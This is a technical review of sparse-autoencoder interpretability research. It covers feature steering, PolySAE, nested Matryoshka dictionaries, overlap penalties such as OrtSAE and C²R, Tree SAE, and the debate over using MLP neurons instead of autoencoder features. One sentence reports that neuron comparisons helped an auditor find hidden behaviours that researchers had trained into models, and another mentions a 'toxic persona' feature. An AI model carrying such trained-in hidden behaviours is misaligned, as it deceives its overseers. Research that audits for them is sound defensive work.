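The paper reports an average improvement of 18%. More than half of the total gain comes from Gemma on Macnoise, where the paper says the older method chose the wrong layers. Without that case, the improvement is about 9%. The reduction in side effects is more consistent. On questions without a conflict, which the models almost always answered correctly before steering, accuracy fell to between 77% and 95% with the full set but stayed at 95% or higher with the key features.

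The eight features together also did better than any one of them alone. So the finding that one feature can beat a large set suggests that a few features chosen by their effects can replace a long list chosen by correlation, not that it's best to use only one.

Large sets can work well too. Liu and colleagues steered with 100 features at a time and compared the results with those from the difference vector, which uses no autoencoder. All four ways of choosing the features beat the difference vector in five of six combinations of model and task. In Llama 2 7B, for example, the best set made 65.6% of movie reviews positive, compared with 45.0% for the difference vector. The exception was knowledge conflicts in Gemma 2 2B, where the difference vector did slightly better. They also found several low-ranked features whose directions closely matched a probe for the desired behaviour, which agrees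 with the evidence from layer 30 that correlation scores misplace some useful features.

### A decoder with interactions

The interactions described so far arise in the layers after the autoencoder. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) argues that the autoencoder itself should represent some of them. In its example, an ordinary dictionary can represent "Starbucks" with "star" and "coffee" features, but a text that happens to mention stars and coffee would get the same representation. Otherwise the dictionary needs a separate feature for the company, which hides the parts.

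PolySAE keeps the usual encoder but adds terms to the decoder for pairs and triples of features that fire together:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i\, a_i + \lambda_2 \sum_{i,j} f_i f_j\, b_{ij} + \lambda_3 \sum_{i,j,k} f_i f_j f_k\, c_{ijk}.$$

When "star" and "coffee" are both active, the vector $b_{ij}$ can add something that neither contributes alone, so a feature's effect on the activation depends on which other features are active. A dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs, too many to give each its own vector, so PolySAE builds all the pair vectors from a small number of shared directions (64 is typically enough). In GPT-2 Small, this makes the autoencoder only about 3% larger.

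Koromilas and colleagues trained ordinary and polynomial versions of three autoencoder designs on four language models. When a classifier could use only one feature, the polynomial versions raised its average F1 by about 8 percentage points, with gains ranging from roughly 12 points on GPT-2 Small to 3 on Gemma 2 2B. This is probably because the interaction terms capture variation between contexts, leaving each feature with a more general meaning.

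Setting $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ to zero turns PolySAE into an ordinary autoencoder, so the interaction terms should lower the reconstruction error if activations contain products of features that a linear decoder misses. PolySAE's error was lower than the ordinary autoencoder's in only three of the 12 comparisons and higher in seven, though always by a small amount. The interaction terms may produce better features without describing anything the language model computes.

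The strength of a learned interaction barely correlates with how often its two features fire on the same token (0.06, compared with 0.82 for the covariance of an ordinary autoencoder's features). To test whether the interactions are meaningful, GPT-4o-mini was used to rate how well 70,000 of them matched the combination of their two features, and 12% scored above 0.9. Rating random pairs in the same way would show how many of these high scores could be due to chance and lenient rating.

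In the steering test, Koromilas and colleagues chose 27 combined concepts and wrote 12 prompts for each. They added the decoder directions of the two parts, $a_i + a_j$, and checked whether the word for the combination moved up among GPT-2's predictions. It moved up on 230 of the 324 prompts and down on three. PolySAE's directions worked better than those of an ordinary autoencoder for 21 of the 27 concepts.

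The vectors contained only the single-feature directions, without the interaction terms, so this result doesn't show that the learned interactions steer the model, although the paper presents it as evidence that they do. It shows that PolySAE's features work better when added than ordinary SAE features, which supports the usual practice of summing directions. The test also favours PolySAE because the concepts came from the paper's own examples of successful PolySAE interactions. In one case, the researchers steered with the directions for "Canada" and "oil" on a prompt about a controversial cross-border pipeline. PolySAE's directions led the model to the intended answer, Keystone XL, while the ordinary ones led it to the Trans Mountain pipeline, which also carries Canadian oil.

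## Can better training or different units avoid these errors?

PolySAE changes how features combine, but most attempted fixes target absorption and splitting. They change the loss or the structure so that training penalizes a general feature for failing to activate where it applies. In 2026, several researchers proposed a more radical change, which is to replace the learned dictionary with the language model's own neurons.

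### Nested dictionaries

Researchers usually compare new repairs with the Matryoshka autoencoder, whose name comes from Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train several dictionaries at once, each containing the one before. The smallest consists of the first $m_1$ features, the next of the first $m_2$, and the largest of all of them. A single encoder computes the activations. Each dictionary then has to reconstruct the input with only its own features, and the loss adds up the errors over the set of sizes $M$:

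$$\hat{x}^{(m)} = b + \sum_{i \le m} f_i\, d_i, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in M} \lVert x - \hat{x}^{(m)} \rVert^2.$$

The toy data from the absorption experiments can illustrate the effect. The parent occurs alone in 20% of inputs and with the child in 5%. Suppose two dictionaries both contain the parent's feature, but only the larger one contains the child's. The errors below are calculated, not experimental results.

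| Arrangement | Error, small dictionary | Error, large dictionary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbed: the parent's feature is silent when the child is present | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 |
| Separate: the parent's feature fires whenever the parent is present | 0.050 | 0 | 0.050 |
| Hedged: the parent's feature tilts 7 degrees towards the child | 0.041 | 0.003 | 0.044 |

An ordinary autoencoder has only the large dictionary, where the absorbed and separate arrangements both have zero error, so training favors the absorbed one, which is sparser. In the small dictionary the errors differ, because it has no feature for the child concept. When both concepts are present, the reconstruction misses both unless the parent's feature fires, which halves the error by leaving only the child missing.

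The last row shows the drawback. The small dictionary is narrow by design, so it can lower its error by hedging. The large dictionary limits this, because the tilt causes an error on inputs with the parent alone, and the child's feature can't correct that error without a negative activation. The best compromise is a tilt of 7 degrees, compared with 13 for the small dictionary alone. A Matryoshka dictionary can therefore have less absorption but slightly worse decoder directions for steering.

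Nesting also protects a parent feature only from absorption by features outside the smallest dictionary that contains it. If the parent and child are both among the first $m_1$ features, every reconstruction includes both, so absorption again doesn't increase the reconstruction error. Bussmann and colleagues also tried drawing the dictionary sizes at random for each batch, which should separate more parent-child pairs.

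### Penalties on similar features

An absorbing feature contains part of its parent's direction, so the two decoder directions overlap. OrtSAE, which Korznikov and colleagues introduced in 2025, penalises this overlap. According to Jin and colleagues, OrtSAE finds each feature's closest neighbour by cosine similarity during training and penalises that similarity. Comparing every pair of features would take too long, so the method splits the dictionary into random groups and applies the penalty only at intervals.

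*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) instead penalizes overlap between all pairs of features, to let researchers change one concept without disturbing others. The loss includes the squares of these overlaps, which are measured by the products $D^\top D$, where $D$ is the matrix of decoder directions.

Such penalties may reduce absorption only weakly, because an absorbing feature can overlap little with its parent. The "short" feature, for example, had a similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S. In the batch TopK dictionaries that Jin and colleagues trained, the average feature had a neighbour with a similarity of 0.33, so an absorbing feature's closest neighbour will often be a feature other than its parent. A penalty can also force apart directions that overlap in the language model itself.

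Jin and colleagues' own method, C²R, also considers how two similar features divide their inputs. Let $Z_i$ be the list of feature $i$'s activations over a batch, and $\lVert Z_i \rVert$ the square root of the sum of their squares. If one feature fires at strength 1 on 100 inputs, this length is 10. If two features cover 50 inputs each, each length is 7.1 and the total is 14.1. The L1 penalty is the same in both cases, if the decoder directions have equal length, so it gives no reason to prefer a single feature. C²R adds

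$$\mathcal{L}_{C^2R} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho_i^2\, \big(\lVert Z_i \rVert + \lVert Z_{j(i)} \rVert\big),$$

where $n$ is the number of features, $j(i)$ is the closest neighbour of feature $i$, and $\rho_i$ is their similarity, or zero if it is negative. The weight $\rho_i^2$ prevents the penalty from merging unrelated features.

The paper describes this as a theoretical guarantee against splitting and absorption, under a condition that held for 88.1% of the absorbing pairs tested. The condition is important. Let $A$ be the parent's total squared activation on inputs without the child, and $B$ the child's. The sum of the two lengths is smallest when the child's feature carries a share

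$$\frac{1}{1+\sqrt{A/B}}$$

of the parent, not when it carries none. At the median ratio that Jin and colleagues measured, about 82, this share is 10%. Below it, the lengths favour more absorption, and only the weight $\rho_i^2$ pushes the other way. The last part of the repair therefore comes from penalising overlap, much as in OrtSAE.

### The scores side by side

Jin and colleagues trained all these designs, except the all-pairs penalty, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 features and an average of 100 active. The table gives averages over five training runs, with 95% confidence intervals for absorption. The reconstruction score measures how much of the model's predictive performance remains when the reconstruction replaces the activation, with 1 being perfect.

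| Method | Absorption | Reconstruction | Similarity to closest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch TopK | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 0.9621 | 0.33 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 0.9615 | 0.10 |
| C²R | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 0.9628 | 0.10 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 0.9597 | 0.19 |

The Matryoshka dictionaries clearly have the lowest absorption in this comparison, although the paper's text says that C²R does. They had the lowest absorption in five of the six settings that Jin and colleagues tested, including Llama 3 8B. The exception was Qwen3 8B, where every method scored below 0.01. The difference between C²R and OrtSAE is small compared with the uncertainty in each.

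Jin and colleagues prefer C²R because Matryoshka autoencoders reconstruct activations less well. The loss here is small (0.0024 on the reconstruction score), and at layer 20 the Matryoshka dictionary reconstructed as well as C²R and better than batch TopK. Matryoshka autoencoders therefore seem worth using for someone who cares mainly about absorption.

The last column is less informative than it seems, because an untrained dictionary of random directions would do as well on it as OrtSAE or C²R. Jin and colleagues treat a low similarity between neighbours as a sign that features are indivisible. But by the formula for random directions, 65,536 of them in 2,304 dimensions would also have a similarity of about 0.10 to their closest neighbours.

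A low absorption score doesn't guarantee a good dictionary either. When the researchers applied the C²R penalty to all pairs instead of closest neighbours, absorption fell from 0.059 to 0.026. But the reconstruction score dropped from 0.963 to 0.944, and the average similarity to the closest neighbour rose from 0.10 to 0.57.

### A dictionary with parents and children

*Tree SAE* builds the hierarchy into the dictionary. It arranges the features in layers and assigns each one a parent in a lower layer, or none. A child $c$ can fire only if its parent $p$ does:

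$$f_c^*(x) = \begin{cases} f_c(x) & \text{if } f_p^*(x) > 0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A child can therefore never fully replace its assigned parent in the way that the "short" feature replaces the S feature. Partial absorption is still possible, because the parent's activation only has to be above zero. To discourage it, the loss trains each layer, together with those below it, to reconstruct the input, as in a Matryoshka autoencoder. Every few thousand steps, training moves children that have stopped firing to parents that fire often or leave large errors.

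The paper found that two features firing together is weak evidence that they are parent and child. One feature fired mainly on words about time, such as "today" and "morning", but also faintly on words like "Republican" and "Democrat". The usual test therefore counted a feature for those political words as one of its children. The paper adds a second test, which requires the decoder directions of both parent and child to resemble a probe trained to detect the child's concept. This excludes the political feature and keeps one for "Monday".

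In GPT-2 Small, with 24,576 features and an L0 of 32 to 80, tree autoencoders had about as little absorption and splitting as Matryoshka ones, and far less than TopK ones. They also reconstructed activations better than both. The experiment included Matching Pursuit autoencoders too, which Costa, Fel and colleagues developed to capture hierarchies (*From Flat to Hierarchical*, 2025). These reconstructed activations best of all but had more absorption and splitting than TopK ones, which is consistent with their poor match to the true features in SynthSAEBench.

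The strict gate leaves more features that never fire than other designs do, and the paper suggests a softer gate as a remedy. The strict gate also suits spelling better than meaning, where hierarchies are looser. In a passage that mentions a pig but isn't about mammals, it would either keep the pig feature from firing or make the mammal feature fire needlessly.

### Keeping the features that survive retraining

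Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, address a different weakness, the features that change from one training run to the next. They started with a public Matryoshka dictionary of about 65,000 features for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and repeated a cycle seven times:

1. They scored each feature in the smallest nested dictionary by how strongly it affects the model's next-word predictions. On each token the score is $|f_j\, (g \cdot d_j)|$, where $g$ is the gradient of the prediction loss and $d_j$ is the decoder direction at length 1. They used the 99th percentile over tokens.
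2. They kept the smallest set of features that made up 90% of the total score. This set is the core.
3. They trained a new dictionary in which every nested reconstruction includes the core. They copied and froze the core's encoder directions, and started everything else from random values, including the whole decoder.

The last two cores had 197 features in common. To check that these features were useful, Martin-Linares and Ling trained one dictionary with them as its core and another with 197 random encoder directions instead. The random core's activity fell towards zero during training, while the distilled core stayed in use.

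New dictionaries built around the 197 core features had less absorption than ordinary Matryoshka dictionaries and did better on RAVEL, which tests swapping facts between entities such as Tokyo and Paris. Their label scores dropped sharply when very few features could be active. The core features were exempt from the sparsity limit in these experiments, so the new dictionaries had extra active features, but the trends were similar when the limit also applied to the core.

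The 197 features are only 0.3% of the dictionary, and finding them took seven training runs. Freezing the encoder directions makes detection consistent, but the decoder still starts from scratch each time. A core feature could therefore respond to much the same inputs in two dictionaries but steer the model in somewhat different directions.

### Do the repairs improve steering?

Jin and colleagues, Martin-Linares and Ling, and *Tree SAE* did not test how amplifying features changes the text a model generates. The closest evidence comes from experiments that swapped or removed features. The distilled dictionaries scored higher on RAVEL, but C²R scored about the same as the batch TopK dictionary it builds on.

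To test feature removal, Jin and colleagues used two SAEBench scores. The first is the automated version of SHIFT, which removes features to make a classifier ignore a misleading attribute. The second measures whether removing one concept's features damages only the classifier for that concept.

| Method | Removing a misleading attribute | Removing one concept only |
|---|---|---|
| Batch TopK | 0.035 | 0.005 |
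| OrtSAE | 0.086 | 0.006 |
| C²R | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Matryoshka | 0.117 | 0.037 |

The methods with less absorption did better on both scores. We would expect this if absorption is the cause, because removing a feature works only where the feature fires. But the comparison covers only four methods on one layer. The audit of SAEBench found the first score unreliable, and the second is very low for every method.

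There is less reason to expect better results from turning features up, because absorption leaves the parent's decoder direction mostly unchanged. Nesting also doesn't seem to make a feature's effects more consistent. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, value-like features with a single consistent effect were even rarer in the Matryoshka dictionary than in the TopK one.

### The model's own neurons

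All these repairs still require someone to choose a width, a sparsity level and a random seed. MLP neurons require none of these choices. Each layer of a language model contains an MLP, a block that computes thousands of numbers from its input and uses each one to scale a fixed vector. In most current models the calculation is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_j a_j(x)\, w_j, \qquad a_j(x) = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_j \cdot x)\,(u_j \cdot x).$$

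Here $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ and $w_j$ is its output vector. SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, acts as a gate that mostly closes when $g_j \cdot x$ is negative. The second factor can be positive or negative, so a neuron can push in either direction along its output vector. Researchers often study these two directions, or poles, separately.

The sum resembles an autoencoder's decoder, but it has no reconstruction error. Its parts come from the model's own training, so there is no second training run that could introduce hedging or absorption. If a neuron for words that start with S did not activate on "short", that exception would be part of the model's computation, not an artifact of training an autoencoder.

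In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features, and used them to trace the circuits behind particular behaviours. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues had found that features explained a behaviour with far fewer parts than neurons did, but the neurons they used were single entries of the model's vectors, not the units inside the MLP.

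### Choosing neurons by what they write

A single neuron often fires on several unrelated things, which is the usual objection to using neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026) argue in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that this matters less if we look at what a neuron adds to the model's output. For example, one neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B fires on text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on text about the Gospel of John. In both cases it adds "John", but an automated description based on when the neuron fires doesn't mention the name.

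Arad and colleagues drew the same distinction, between input and output features, for autoencoders. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented related concepts.

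In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful for detection and steering. Either an AI agent based on Claude or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, using three kinds of evidence: the passages that activate them most, automated descriptions, and a readout of what their output vectors represent in the model. Shone and Dunlap used the selected neuron's output vector as the steering direction.

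They report that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons steered about as well as trained methods. This is notable because neurons need no training or labels, and AxBench found autoencoder features far behind the best trained methods. But well-chosen features also steer much better than AxBench suggested, so the result doesn't show that neurons would beat them. A fair test would use the same concepts, judge and amount of searching for both.

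Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into models. The method compares each neuron in the retrained model with the same neuron in the original. The features of two separately trained autoencoders don't match one-to-one, as the experiments with random seeds showed.

### Is superposition the wrong explanation?

Sparse autoencoders became popular because the superposition hypothesis explained why neurons were hard to interpret. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the main evidence for this hypothesis was misinterpreted. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped find some of that evidence.

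Much of the argument concerns InceptionV1, an image model in whose last layer researchers found almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained it with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader categories rather than unrelated things. For example, one neuron covered many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars. Superposition would instead predict arbitrary combinations when a model has too few neurons.

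Cammarata also re-examined a well-known circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it, and found that no later neuron read that combination. In language models, Cammarata attributes most apparent mixing to neurons growing by association. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

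Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main function, 7% have two related ones, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls the audits behind these figures preliminary and notes that the share with one main function depends on how many weak activations are included and what counts as one thing. That flexibility is a problem because a lenient reader can find a common theme in many lists of examples.

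*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, tested the claim with interventions on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This model sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks, called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in these experts raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single or dominant function, though some had several unrelated meanings.

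AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron. Given a neuron's description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This comparison is easy because random text seldom contains anything close to the concept. In a harder test, replacing a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

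*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply, tested whether this sparsity holds in other models. It measured how many neurons per token each of 23 open models needed to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Explaining one prediction would therefore require examining many more active neurons in the largest model.

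The dispute is mainly about whether networks pack unrelated concepts into single neurons. Even if they don't, the 442,368 MLP neurons of Qwen3 8B all write into a vector with 4,096 entries. Many of their output vectors must therefore overlap, and turning up one neuron can still cause interference.

### The case for keeping autoencoders

According to Martin-Linares and Ling, the clearest advantage of autoencoders is that they can find unexpected structure without labels. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) also recommends this use. When researchers have labelled examples of a concept, a linear probe or a simple classifier usually detects it at least as well as autoencoder features do. An autoencoder is more useful when nobody knows what to look for, as with the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o.

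Autoencoders, unlike probes, don't need labels, but neither do neurons. A better argument for autoencoders over neurons is that they can describe the whole residual stream at one point, including what attention adds when it moves information between tokens. An MLP neuron describes only what one unit in one layer adds. When Gemma 2 2B copied a word's first letter to the position of its answer, a residual-stream autoencoder at that position could represent the letter, but someone looking only at MLP neurons could miss the transfer.

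If a fact depends on many neurons, a single autoencoder feature might also capture their combined effect, so that someone could steer by adjusting only that feature. The feature might miss part of the effect or include something else, so it would still need the usual tests. Splitting can occur in neurons too, as a larger network may have separate neurons for many kinds of car and none for cars in general. This division is in the model itself, but someone who wants to steer towards cars still has to combine several neurons.

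### What neurons don't solve

Steering with a different unit, such as a neuron, avoids the autoencoder's errors, but it is still hard to predict what later layers will do. A neuron's output vector, like a feature's decoder direction, is the same in every context, but its effect can vary. Increasing the "John" neuron's activation might make the model mention the Gospel of John on one prompt and the password program John the Ripper on another. Steering also bypasses the neuron's gate, so it adds the neuron's output even in contexts where the neuron would normally be inactive.

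Steering strength is a problem for neurons too. The website *Neuron Persona Library* pushes every MLP neuron of Qwen3 8B up and down, one at a time, and records how the model answers "Who are you?" The pushes are 0.5 to 1.25 times the typical length of the activation. In 34,220 of 884,736 replies, about 4%, the model described itself as someone or something other than an AI. With one neuron pushed up, it answered that it was a smallpox virus. About a third of replies to strong pushes changed when only the other prompts in the batch changed, though 536 of 580 clear personas came back when the experiment was repeated. The site notes that a neuron may act differently on other prompts. It has no comparison with random directions, so it can't show how many of these personas come from the particular neuron rather than the size of the push.

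Both decoder directions and neurons' output vectors can have non-additive effects when added together, because the interactions arise in later layers. Hewitt, who found that two vectors steered towards an unrelated task when added, advises researchers to expect that a network may respond to any intervention in a complex way, and to focus on strong evaluations. Neurons might still combine more predictably than features, since later layers learned to work with neurons' outputs. Researchers could test this by running Ma and colleagues' additivity test on both kinds of unit at the same layer.
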